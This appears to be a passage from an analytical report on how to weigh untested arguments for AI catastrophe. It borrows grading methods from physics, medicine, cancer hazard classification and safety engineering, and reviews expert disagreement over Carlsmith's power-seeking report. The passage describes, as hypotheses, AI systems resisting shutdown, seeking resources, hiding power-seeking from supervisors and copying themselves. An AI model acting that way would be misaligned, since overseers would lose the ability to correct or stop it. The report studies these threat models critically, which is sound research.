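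Dawid therefore treats none of the three arguments as significant on its own. A good track record can make up for the weakness of a failed search, because scientists who were not clever enough to find rivals would not keep producing theories that pass their tests. This reasoning works only if some theories in the field have already passed tests. Dawid's best example is the Higgs mechanism, which explains how elementary particles get their mass. Almost all physicists trusted it before experiments found the Higgs particle in 2012, though they did not commit to any one detailed version.

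### Physicists against the idea

In *Defend the integrity of physics*, Ellis and Silk (2014) accused Dawid of moving the goalposts. They wrote that nobody can know a theory has no alternatives, since scientists may not have found them yet, and that elegant ideas, such as Lord Kelvin's theory that atoms are vortices, have often misled researchers. They proposed asking the supporters of any theory what observation would persuade them to abandon it. If there is none, Ellis and Silk would not call the theory scientific.

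Rovelli (2016), in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, granted that scientists have always relied on such reasoning to decide which ideas to develop. He objected to the word "confirmation", which means any increase in probability to a Bayesian but something close to proof to everybody else, and thought some string theorists had exploited the ambiguity. He also argued that any theory is the only option under suitable assumptions. Supporters of loop quantum gravity, a rival to string theory, also regard their theory as the only option, because they start from different assumptions.

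Dawid replies to the complaint about the word by saying that he never meant proof. He accepts that no theory has ever been conclusively confirmed without empirical tests and does not expect this to happen in physics. His letter *Non-Empirical But Scientific* (2017), which *Inference* published with a response from Ellis, adds that ordinary evidence depends on the same sort of reasoning. In the late 1990s, measurements of exploding stars suggested that the expansion of the universe was accelerating. Physicists spent several years ruling out other explanations before they agreed, and they then had to infer that they had not overlooked the correct one. Dawid sees no reason why the absence of known alternatives should count only after an experiment.

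Ellis liked this defence, but both men saw a limit to it. People can test the method by checking whether the theories it favours later succeed, but they can't do this for claims that nobody could ever test, such as the existence of other universes.

The method's reliability is also in doubt within physics. According to *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021), general relativity is an awkward example of a theory that people trusted before testing it, because Einstein was checking it against Mercury's orbit as he worked. *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument* objects that the theorem cannot convince anyone who was not already convinced. This objection seems right about a determined sceptic, who can reject one of the theorem's conditions, but it does not help someone who accepts them all and still insists that a failed search for alternatives provides no support.

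Rovelli's objection is strongest when people want to rely on a theory. He says that no sensible person would entrust their life to a prediction of string theory. But when an argument warns of a danger, people risk their lives by assuming it is wrong. A driver wants solid evidence that a bridge will hold before crossing it, but may take another road after hearing a plausible argument that it will fall. Rovelli's standard is right for calling a claim established, but it is too demanding for deciding whether to take precautions.

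### Do Dawid's arguments help the AI theses?

The no-alternatives argument gives little support to the orthogonality thesis, because the thesis has a well-known rival in Kant's view that reason alone can move people to act morally, and some philosophers still defend similar views. The instrumental convergence thesis has rivals too. Agents might have many goals that restrain one another, might defer to people, or might imitate human behaviour without having stable goals. Few researchers have developed these alternatives enough to compare their predictions with those of the thesis. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) treats competition between theories as a source of support, so the thesis would gain more from beating a well-developed rival than from having none.

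If many capable people look for a reliable way to give AI systems the intended goals and do not find one, their failure does provide some evidence that the problem is hard. In the theorem, the problem's difficulty weakens the argument because it is a rival explanation for the failed search, but here it is the conclusion. The failure supports only Carlsmith's premise about the difficulty of alignment, and only modestly, because the search has been short and developers are still improving their methods.

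The track-record argument needs a class of similar, tested theories, and it is unclear which class the AI theses belong to. Theories about how planning programs behave in games have done well, while general reasoning about society has a worse record. In 1798, for example, Thomas Malthus argued that population would always tend to outrun the supply of food, but food production has since grown faster than the population. Dawid and colleagues conclude that their argument could in principle support philosophical theories. But such theories "do not have a record of empirical testing", so nobody could say how much support they get.

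Instrumental convergence also explains why animals, companies and governments all seek resources, but this isn't an unexpected success and adds little support. Omohundro took much of his reasoning from economics and already knew how people and firms behave, so Garber's point about hypotheses built to fit the evidence applies. The growing number of power-seeking theorems isn't an unexpected success either. Dawid doubts a proposal that physicists should trust a theory more if it leads to a lot of new mathematics, because describing a world more complicated than ours might lead to even more.

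The AI theses have one advantage over string theory, because people can build the systems they describe. Ellis and Silk's question can be answered for Goal Pursuit, which someone could give up if capable systems with long-term goals repeatedly passed up opportunities to gain resources or avoid shutdown. The question can't be answered for the weak version of orthogonality, since no number of well-behaved machines could show that a badly behaved one is impossible. That version is so close to a definition that it hardly needs Dawid's kind of support.

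### Thought experiments

The chess robot, the paperclip maker and the machine that cures cancer by giving people tumours are thought experiments. Scientists also use thought experiments. Einstein, for example, imagined a physicist in a closed box in empty space, pulled along by some outside agent, to reason about gravity. Some philosophers believe that imagining such a scene gives people a special kind of insight into the laws of nature.

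Norton (2002), in *Why Thought Experiments Do Not Transcend Empiricism*, holds that thought experiments are ordinary arguments in vivid form, and that any knowledge of the world they provide comes from what people already know. On this view, an assessor should remove the picturesque details, write down the premises and judge the result like any other argument.

Omohundro's robot takes only a few lines:

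1. The robot chooses whatever plan it expects to lead to the most chess.
2. It would play less chess if somebody switched it off.
3. It can foresee this and has some way of preventing it.
4. It cares about nothing except chess.
5. So, unless preventing it costs more chess than it saves, the robot will stop people from switching it off.

The reasoning is valid. The second premise is almost beyond dispute, and the third depends on the robot's abilities. Nearly all the doubt is about the first and last premises, because they assume the robot maximises a single goal. A reader of the story may overlook these assumptions, since it seems natural for a chess robot to care only about chess.

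Norton's method of writing thought experiments out as arguments also helps when two of them seem to support opposite conclusions, as Carlsmith's billion-dollar cheque and Thorstad's bank robbery do. The two arguments do not conflict, because only Thorstad's has a premise about an agent who cares about other people. Carlsmith and Thorstad disagree about whether an advanced AI system would resemble that agent, and neither thought experiment has a premise about that.

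In *On Thought Experiments* (2002), Norton adds that thought experiments can go wrong but people can still use them reliably, which he takes as evidence that they are arguments. There are standards for telling good arguments from bad ones, but it is hard to see what the standards for a special kind of insight would be. *Norton and the Logic of Thought Experiments* (2016) objects to the idea that logical form makes a thought experiment good, and concludes that by Norton's own standards no thought experiment is justified in any deep sense by its form. This is less of a problem for an assessor who uses logical form only to find the premises and then looks for evidence about each one.

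### When the argument itself may be flawed

Premises can be false and reasoning can contain mistakes, so an assessor also needs a way to allow for the chance that an argument fails. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to do this for scientific reports that put the probability of a disaster very low. They point out that such a report really gives the probability on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is:

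P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose the report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is. The total probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Their test case was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which some people feared could create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, which is certainly smaller than the chance of an error in the physics.

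Ord and colleagues note that doubts about an argument reduce a very high estimate just as they increase a very low one. They expected the correction to matter little for moderate estimates, but they had in mind arguments that are only slightly likely to be flawed. A long philosophical argument about machines that do not exist yet is quite likely to be flawed, so the same formula changes a moderate estimate considerably.

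The following numbers are invented to illustrate the method and are not estimates. Suppose that catastrophe has a 50% probability if a certain argument about AI is sound, that there is a 20% chance that it is sound, and that all other considerations put the probability at 2%. The total is:

0.50 × 0.20 + 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.10 + 0.016 = 0.116, or 11.6%

A critic who reduced the chance of soundness from 20% to zero would bring the total down to 2%, not to zero. Refuting an argument removes the support it gave and leaves the reader with everything else they know. In this case that might include other routes to catastrophe, such as the deliberate misuse of AI, or a better argument that nobody has thought of yet. It also includes reasons for optimism, such as the strong incentive companies have to avoid disasters. If a reader thinks that these considerations put the probability at 15%, the same argument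 has a different effect:

| Chance that the argument is sound | Total if other considerations give 2% | Total if other considerations give 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 26% | 32.5% |
| 20% | 11.6% | 22% |
| 0% | 2% | 15% |

Two people could agree that an argument has a 20% chance of being sound, yet their estimates of the danger could differ by a factor of almost two. Criticizing the argument cannot resolve that difference.

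Ord and colleagues also divide soundness into parts. The probability that an argument is sound is the probability that its background theory is adequate, times the probability that its model applies the theory adequately, given an adequate theory, times the probability that its calculations are correct. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

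For an argument that relies on a power-seeking theorem, the last factor is close to 1, because mathematicians can check the proof. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that decision theory has an 80% chance of adequately describing advanced AI, and a model with randomly scattered goals has a 25% chance of adequately describing the systems people will deploy. Multiplying these gives the 20% chance of soundness used above. Checking the proof again would barely raise that chance, but evidence that raised the 25% to 50% would double it and bring the total to 21.2%.

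A second argument also adds support if it is independent of the first. If two independent arguments each have a 20% chance of being sound, there is a 36% chance that at least one is. If the probability of catastrophe is 50% when at least one argument is sound and 2% otherwise, adding the second argument raises the total probability from 11.6% to about 19.3%. The increase is smaller if both arguments depend on the same assumption about deployed systems, which has a 25% chance of being true, and each also depends on a separate, independent claim with an 80% chance of being true. Each argument still has a 20% chance of being sound, but the chance that at least one is sound is only 24%, and the total probability of catastrophe is about 13.5%. Two arguments that both treat trained systems as single-minded planners are much closer to this second case.

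None of these inputs was measured. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the use of such numbers by comparing AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers had no large statistical trials either, and people deciding about risks must often rely on imprecise and contested expert judgements. An assessor who followed the IPCC's rules and published no such figure could still use the formula privately to see which judgement matters most. In the worked example, doubling the 2% raises the total from 11.6% to 13.2%, while halving the 20% chance of soundness reduces it to 6.8%.

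## How do medicine and engineering grade reasoning from mechanisms?

Doctors, toxicologists and safety engineers often have to make decisions before anybody can test the reasoning behind them. Much of that reasoning is mechanistic, meaning that it infers an effect from the steps by which a cause would produce it. The argument for instrumental convergence is also mechanistic, since it infers that a capable planner with a goal will notice that resources would help and set out to get them. The IPCC has no rule for weighing an unchecked theory, but these professions have written criteria for mechanistic reasoning, in some cases after a plausible example of it had led to deaths.

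### The arrhythmia trial

Reviewers in evidence-based medicine rank types of evidence, and *The failure of drug repurposing for COVID-19* describes the usual order. Randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets a treatment, come first, along with reviews that combine them. Observational studies of patients come next, then animal and laboratory research, and finally theory and expert opinion. Gordon Guyatt and colleagues, quoted in *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?*, wanted doctors to stop treating "pathophysiologic rationale", or reasoning from how a disease works, as sufficient grounds for a decision.

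The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the standard example of why medicine grades reasoning from mechanisms as weak evidence. People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, and those with many are more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppress the extra beats, so by the 1980s doctors were prescribing them, hoping to prevent deaths.

The trial enrolled 1,498 patients who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, according to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*. The investigators gave 755 of them either encainide or flecainide and the other 743 a placebo. They stopped the trial early, after an average of ten months, because patients on the drugs were about 2.5 times as likely to die (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5) and 3.6 times as likely to die of an irregular heartbeat (1.7 to 7.9). In all, 63 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 on placebo.

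The first step of the reasoning was correct, since the investigators had checked beforehand that the drugs suppressed the extra beats in the patients they enrolled. The mistake was to assume that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths. Both drugs also slow the electrical signals that make heart muscle contract, and in damaged muscle a slowed signal can loop back and start a fatal rhythm. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes the extra deaths to the scars and poor blood supply that heart attacks had left behind.

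Other medical advice failed in similar ways. Experts once advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, because a baby lying on its back seemed more likely to choke on vomit. Comparative studies later showed that the advice had led to tens of thousands of avoidable cot deaths. Doctors also expected oestrogen to prevent heart deaths by lowering fats in the blood, which *Reinforced reasoning in medicine* cites as another false prediction from a mechanism.

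People remember these cases because the reasoning failed, so they don't show how often it fails. Drug development gives a rough idea of the rate. Almost every drug that enters human trials has a plausible mechanism and promising laboratory results, yet about nine in ten never reach the market. Some are ineffective or harmful, and companies drop others for commercial reasons.

### Complete chains and opposing effects

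Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2010), in *Evidence-based mechanistic reasoning*, argued that good reasoning from mechanisms should count as evidence that a treatment works, and that poor reasoning is unreliable in the way a poorly run trial is. Good reasoning must have a chain of inference that is "not incomplete", meaning that no link is missing between the treatment and the outcome patients care about. It must also take account of complexity, including the possibility that the treatment has other effects that cancel or outweigh the intended one.

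The reasoning behind the heart drugs failed both conditions. The reasoning for pressing on a bleeding wound easily meets them, because the causal chain is short and a few minutes of pressure have few other effects. Howick nevertheless thinks the low ranking of mechanistic reasoning is acceptable on the whole, though he holds that such reasoning can provide strong evidence in "certain well-defined cases" (quoted in *Evaluating the UK House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's position*).

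Weak mechanistic reasoning also makes trial results less trustworthy. *The failure of drug repurposing for COVID-19* attributes many of the pandemic's disappointments to this problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers test 100 drugs, of which 5 work. Their trials detect 80% of the working drugs and wrongly pass 5% of the useless ones. On average, they will get 4 true positives and 4.75 false ones, so fewer than half of their positive results will be correct. If good mechanistic evidence had first cut the list to 20 drugs, including the 5 that work, the false positives would fall to 0.75 and about 84% of the positive results would be correct.

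Parkkinen, Wallmann and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Evidence of Mechanisms in Medicine*, want reviewers to grade evidence of mechanisms explicitly, alongside evidence from trials. They distinguish a "psychologically compelling story" about a mechanism from evidence that the mechanism exists. They argue that in the case of the heart drugs there was little reason to treat extra beats as a stand-in for deaths, and that a proper look at the evidence might have kept doctors from recommending the drugs.

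Under their procedure, reviewers write out the proposed mechanism and ask how well researchers have confirmed each part of it and where the gaps are. They also ask whether the mechanism could account for the full size of the effect, and look for counteracting mechanisms and evidence that these are weaker. According to the book's chapter *Evaluating Evidence of Mechanisms*, reviewers judge the methods of each study behind a step, how well the researchers carried them out, and how stable the results are.

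Reviewers rate the quality of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low, depending on how likely further research is to change their confidence. They also assign the claim one of seven statuses: established, provisionally established, arguable, speculative, arguably false, provisionally ruled out or ruled out. A claim is established only if high-quality evidence justifies high confidence in it. It is arguable if, for example, low-quality evidence justifies high confidence, and speculative if it fits none of the other levels.

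The two scales separate questions that a single probability would combine. Suppose the present evidence justifies 75% confidence in a claim, but reviewers know that one more study would move the figure to either 50% or 100%. Parkkinen and colleagues would not treat the claim as even provisionally established, because the reviewers' confidence is about to change.

Parkkinen and colleagues' rule for missing tests matters most for AI. GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence, originally defined quality by the chance that further research would change reviewers' confidence. Its developers dropped this definition because, where nobody is likely to do more research, confidence is unlikely to change and weak evidence would look strong. Parkkinen and colleagues kept the definition but ask what further research could show in principle, so a trial that would be unethical or impossible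 to run still counts as missing evidence. Under this rule, existing arguments about human extinction don't get a better grade because nobody can run an experiment on it.

A good mechanism usually cannot establish a causal claim alone. Parkkinen and colleagues require evidence of a correlation between cause and effect as well as evidence of a mechanism that explains it. They allow that an established mechanism can, in some circumstances, be good evidence of the correlation.

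### When a mechanism changes a cancer classification

Toxicologists can't test a suspected carcinogen by giving it to people and waiting twenty years, so they have come to give mechanisms more weight. The World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classifies substances by how strong the evidence is that they cause cancer. Under IARC's *Preamble* (2019), a working group of experts judges studies of people, studies of animals and mechanistic evidence separately, then combines the three judgements.

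The working group calls mechanistic evidence strong if several different experimental systems give consistent results and the results as a whole are coherent. It calls the evidence limited if it is suggestive but narrow or inconsistent, and inadequate if there are few or no data, however plausible the theory.

Much of the assessment uses a list of ten key characteristics of carcinogens, such as damaging DNA, suppressing the immune system or causing chronic inflammation. Researchers compiled the list from traits that known human carcinogens share. The experts check for these properties and do not need to confirm one detailed account of how a tumour forms, which makes them less likely to fix on a favourite theory.

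The effect on the classification can be large. This is what happens when a substance clearly causes cancer in animals and the studies of people are inadequate:

| Mechanistic evidence | Classification |
|---|---|
| Limited, inadequate, or strong only in experimental systems | Possibly carcinogenic |
| Strong in human cells or tissues | Probably carcinogenic |
| Strong in people exposed to the substance | Carcinogenic |
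| Strong evidence that the mechanism in the animals does not operate in humans | Not classifiable |

Mechanistic evidence can therefore raise a substance to the top category without any adequate study of cancer in people. Strong evidence that a substance belongs to the same class as a known or probable carcinogen is generally enough for "probably carcinogenic". Strong evidence of the key characteristics is enough for "possibly carcinogenic", even without clear evidence from animals. Mechanistic evidence can also lower the classification, as in the last row.

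IARC gives weight to mechanisms only within limits, because what it calls mechanistic evidence comes from experiments. Calculations from a molecule's structure can corroborate that evidence but usually can't make it strong on their own. IARC's list of the key characteristics of carcinogens also depends on known carcinogens. AI risk assessors can't make a similar list, because no AI system has disempowered humanity.

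IARC's caution about oxidative stress, a kind of chemical damage to cells, does apply to AI. Harmless substances can also cause it, so working groups give this characteristic little weight unless others accompany it. An AI system's request for more computing time is a similarly ambiguous sign of danger, since almost any useful system will sometimes need more. Hiding the request from its supervisors would be stronger evidence.

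IARC's categories describe the strength of the evidence, not the size of the danger. The agency notes that "not classifiable" is not a finding of safety and often means that the research has large gaps. A low grade for an argument about AI would need the same note.

### Pedigree scores

Funtowicz and Ravetz, in *Indicators*, designed their method for numbers that scientists give to policymakers. They wanted each number to carry a record of how people had produced it, which they called its pedigree. For research results, the pedigree has four parts, each with a score from 0 to 4:

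| Score | Theoretical structure | Data | Acceptance by peers | Consensus in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Established theory | Experimental | Total | All but cranks |
| 3 | Theoretically based model | Historical or field | High | All but rebels |
| 2 | Computational model | Calculated | Medium | Competing schools |
| 1 | Statistical processing | Educated guesses | Low | Embryonic field |
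| 0 | Definitions | Uneducated guesses | None | No opinion |

Funtowicz and Ravetz tried the method on a forecast by the World Resources Institute, a think tank, that the world would warm by roughly 1.5 to 4.5 °C by 2030. *Nature* had criticised the forecast in 1987. The forecast scored (2, 2, 3, 1). Theory scored 2 because the forecast came from a computer model that had no fully effective theory of the climate behind it, and data scored 2 because modellers had calculated most of them. Peer acceptance was high, at 3, but the state of the field scored 1 because the field was still embryonic.

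A missing test lowers the data score but not the theory score, so a reader can see which part of the support is weak. Adding up the scores hides this. PBL, the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, describes a measure of strength that divides the total score by the maximum. The warming forecast would get 8 out of 16, or 0.5. A number with an established theory, total acceptance and only uneducated guesses for data, in a field with no opinion, would also get 0.5.

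PBL's guide recommends plotting the strength of each input against its influence on the result, because a weak input matters little if the result barely depends on it. In *Combining Quantitative and Qualitative Measures of Uncertainty in Model‐Based Environmental Assessment*, Van Der Sluijs and colleagues (2005) applied the approach to four cases and found that it worked for both complex models and simple calculations.

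Definitions score 0 in the theory column, even though the weakest version of the orthogonality thesis is hard to doubt because it is so close to a definition. Pedigree scores grade the support for an estimate, not the truth of a statement, and a definition supports no estimate of how often something will happen. An assessor could therefore use the scores only for numbers such as the probability that a deployed system seeks power.

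### Safety cases

Engineers who build aircraft, railways and nuclear plants often have to make a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The main claim rests on narrower claims, and each of those rests on evidence such as tests, calculations or inspections. For example, the claim that a train can always stop in time might depend on claims about the brakes, the signals and the driver.

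Standards are often stricter where a failure would be worse. Under DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, software whose failure could destroy the aircraft must meet 71 objectives, 33 of them with an independent check (Rushby 2017). Software at the lowest level Rushby lists must meet 26 objectives, 5 of them with an independent check.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed a stricter form of safety case in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), partly because they had seen ordinary ones work poorly on systems that use machine learning. They want mostly deductive arguments, in which the conclusion follows if the supporting claims are true, so any doubt is about those claims. Engineers must also search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the case, and write counter-cases that argue for the opposite conclusion. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*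 (2024) describes the search for defeaters as a way to reduce confirmation bias.

A defeater can be rebutting or undercutting. Suppose someone claims that a refrigerator is cold because its thermometer reads 4 °C. Finding warm milk inside would rebut the claim, while finding that the thermometer is broken would undercut the argument without showing that the refrigerator is warm. Much of the criticism of the power-seeking theorems is undercutting, because it challenges the inference from the model to real systems and leaves open whether those systems are dangerous.

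Bloomfield and Rushby hold that no single measurement can capture confidence in a case, but many engineers have tried to calculate one. The result depends on how the claims in the case are related. If a conclusion needs five independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being true, the probability that all five are true is 59%. If nobody knows how the claims are related, that probability could be anywhere from 50%, when no two can be false together, to 90%, when they are all true or all false together.

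Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 such proposals for NASA. They knew of little evidence that any of the methods would give trustworthy results when used by working engineers. The proponents had usually offered one example with a plausible answer, and had not run a controlled experiment or checked their method against past cases. Graydon and Holloway also found counterexamples, and other researchers have since designed methods to avoid them. A method that avoids the known counterexamples still needs a record of correct answers, and catastrophic failures are too rare to provide one quickly.

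In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument that an advanced AI model cannot help people carry out harmful cyberattacks. They found it hard to put numbers on their confidence, although trying to do so improved the safety case. To make the numbers easier to reproduce, they ran a Delphi exercise with language models in place of human experts. In a Delphi exercise, participants give estimates, see a summary of the others' answers and revise their own. Using language models makes the process more transparent, but similar models probably share mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that the numbers are right.

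When direct tests are missing, whoever claims in a safety case that the system is safe has the burden of proof. The arguments for AI catastrophe look much stronger when they are used to challenge that claim. Someone who uses instrumental convergence to predict catastrophe has to support every step, but someone who raises it as a defeater only has to show that the developer has not answered a credible doubt. The developer could answer it by showing, for example, that the system has no long-term goals or that people can always shut it down. A good defeater can justify delay or further tests, but it doesn't establish that the harm will happen.

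### Instrumental convergence as a mechanism

Parkkinen and colleagues' procedure suits instrumental convergence best, because it begins with a chain of steps. Suppose the claim is that a highly capable AI system, trained roughly as companies train systems now, will seek resources or resist shutdown in ways nobody intended. The grades below are illustrative and cover only the reasoning and the older examples already described, not experiments on recent systems.

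| Step | Support | Main gap | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Training leaves the system with a lasting goal | Simple game-playing agents act as if they had one | Language models may have no stable goal | Speculative |
| 2. Resources, or staying switched on, would help it reach that goal | Near-definition, theorems, chess programs | Some goals are quickly finished or include deferring to people | Established for open-ended goals |
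| 3. The system notices this and considers such plans | Its general ability to plan | Training might leave a blind spot | Arguable |
| 4. Nothing else it values, and no safeguard, outweighs the advantage | Very little | Other values, obedience, the chance of getting caught | Speculative |

Step 2 gets the top grade because further research is very unlikely to change anyone's mind about whether resources help a chess player. Most of the theoretical work has gone into this step. Steps 1 and 4 are speculative because a good study could greatly raise or lower confidence in them.

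The whole claim needs all four steps, so it can't be graded higher than the weakest of them and is therefore speculative. In this scheme, "speculative" doesn't mean improbable, and someone could accept the grade while thinking the claim has an even chance of being true. The catastrophic version of the claim would need further steps.

Step 4 covers the kind of mistake doctors made with the heart drugs, when they were right about the main effect but overlooked another. With AI, the overlooked effects could make matters better or worse. Training that penalises open power-seeking might remove the tendency, or it might teach the system to hide it. We can identify both possibilities by reasoning, but reasoning gives us no good way to compare how large the two effects would be.

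The grades also depend on the system. If engineers deliberately built a planner with a single open-ended goal, step 1 would be true by construction, and only the safeguards would remain to be assessed in step 4. An assessor would therefore have to grade a separate chain for each kind of system.

### Which criteria carry over

Some of these criteria need only careful reading, and others need data that nobody has about the catastrophe itself:

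| Criterion | Field | Usable for an untested AI argument? |
|---|---|---|
| The chain has no missing steps | Medicine | Yes |
| The argument lists its assumptions, and the conclusion follows from them | Engineering | Yes |
| The reasoner has looked for effects that could mask or reverse the predicted one | Medicine, engineering | Yes, though their size is unknown |
| Several experimental systems give consistent results | Cancer hazards | Only for single steps |
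| The agent resembles others known to cause the harm | Cancer hazards | No, because there are no known cases |
| Independent data support the estimate | Modelling | No |
| Cause and effect are correlated | Medicine | No |

The criteria that require data about the outcome give every argument about AI catastrophe the same bottom score, including optimistic ones such as the claim that intelligent machines would be kind. These criteria rightly prevent anyone from calling such a claim established, but they can't separate a careful argument from a careless one. To do that, an assessor has to rely on the first three rows, where an author like Carlsmith, who lists his premises and discusses what might block each step, scores higher than one who moves directly from "resources are useful" to "the machine will take ours".

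However, an author who lists every step, states every assumption and discusses a dozen masking effects can still be wrong about which of those effects will dominate. The three criteria also require judgement about when a chain is complete and which omitted effects matter, so they are only useful if different readers tend to reach similar verdicts.

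## Do careful readers agree on how strong an argument is?

Open Philanthropy, which employed Carlsmith when he wrote his report on power-seeking AI, asked philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers to review it. Twelve of the reviews are public. The reviewers assigned probabilities to his six premises and to the conclusion that power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked almost the same questions of 21 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests.

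### Twelve reviews of one argument

| Premise | Carlsmith | Reviewers, lowest to highest | Superforecasters' median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 10% to over 99% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 20% to 90% | 90% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 40% | 0.1% to 95% | 58% |
| Power-Seeking | 65% | 10% to 95% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | under 1% to 95% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 50% to 98% | 40% |
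| The whole argument | 5% | 0.00002% to over 77% | 1% |

A few reviewers skipped or merged premises, and the row for Catastrophe leaves out one answer that may come from a misreading.

The highest estimate for the whole argument is nearly four million times the lowest. Half of the reviewers, though, gave estimates between 0.5% and 12%, a range that is wide but narrow enough to discuss.

Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking are the premises closest to the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses. Thorstad's 0.1% for Alignment Difficulty is an outlier, but the other reviewers still ranged from 15% to 95%. Working alone at first, the superforecasters gave estimates from 5% to 100% for Alignment Difficulty and from 0.001% to 100% for Power-Seeking. As a group, they ended up judging alignment to be harder than Carlsmith did, but they expected much less harm to follow.

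These numbers are rough, because reviewers were asked only for "a loose sense" of how they regarded a claim. The estimates also date from 2021 to 2023, and the lowest ones for Possibility (10% among the reviewers, 5% among the superforecasters) are already hard to defend. Some answers are also inconsistent with each other. One superforecaster's six answers multiply to about 0.4%, but the same person put the overall probability at 15%.

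Two of the most worried reviewers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Nate Soares, suspected that the format itself led to a "multi-stage fallacy", in which someone divides an event into many steps, doubts each step a little and ends up with too low a probability for the event. This can happen when people forget to assume, at each step, that the earlier ones have already occurred.

Several reasons recur in the reviews. Some of the optimists thought such systems were a long way off. Others expected "warning shots", smaller accidents that would lead people to correct the problem in time, but Soares and Kokotajlo doubted that the warnings would come or that people would respond well. Reviewers on both sides wanted a clearer account of what it means for a system to plan or to understand its strategic position. So only some of the disagreement is about the two theses, and much of it is about timing and how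 competently society would react.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, wrote in his review, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, that instrumental convergence was the least convincing part of the argument. He was wary of describing AI systems by their "objectives" because the word suggests a single-minded agent. His counterexample is a couch potato who makes plans and understands the world well enough to know that power is useful, but mostly stays at home playing video games. Garfinkel doubted that small changes to such a person's goals would make them try to seize power.

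Carlsmith replied, as in his billion-dollar cheque example, that a couch potato would do a few jumping jacks for that much money. He thought the real question was whether developers could build something that outperformed people at science, strategy and persuasion but was as harmless as a couch potato, though he accepted that some brilliant scientists are like couch potatoes in other respects. He has since called the discussion of instrumental convergence "one of the weakest parts" of his report, so he and Garfinkel largely agree about where the argument needs work.

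Careful readers disagree far less about the quality of the reasoning than about the conclusion. Garfinkel found Carlsmith's report "very reasonable and balanced" and much clearer than almost anything else on the subject, and he put the probability of catastrophe at 0.4%. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, called it "clear, extensive, and well-reasoned" and put the probability above 77%. If asked to grade the report's reasoning, the two might have given it similar marks.

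### Eight weeks of discussion

Reviewers who work separately may disagree because they have not heard each other's reasons. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested whether discussion would help (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the project, recruited eleven sceptics, who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and eleven concerned participants, whom it expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

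For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read background material, argued on an online forum and talked in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but only partly because of the discussion. Three of the six members who lowered their estimates cited government and public reactions to AI, which were changing quickly after the release of GPT-4.

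Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain their disagreement. The groups also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic put the chance that AI would surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 at 90%, and the median concerned participant put it at 88%.

Participants and organisers suggested about 250 questions whose answers would be known by 2030. One of the best was whether independent testers would find an AI system able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. On average, learning the answer would reduce the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

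Rosenberg and colleagues traced the disagreement to longer-term expectations. The groups differed over how soon AI would far exceed people in every relevant field, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everybody, and how well society would respond. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Their median probabilities for a broader set of disasters over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% and 30%.

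The two groups made these forecasts from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group noted that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, had often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics tended to think were of little use for forecasting.

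This last difference matters most for a grading scheme. The groups disagreed about how much weight a type of evidence deserves, so hearing more arguments of that type was unlikely to help them agree. The sceptics' caution is reasonable, but it doesn't by itself justify an estimate as low as 0.1%, because even if one argument is doubtful, catastrophe could happen in other ways.

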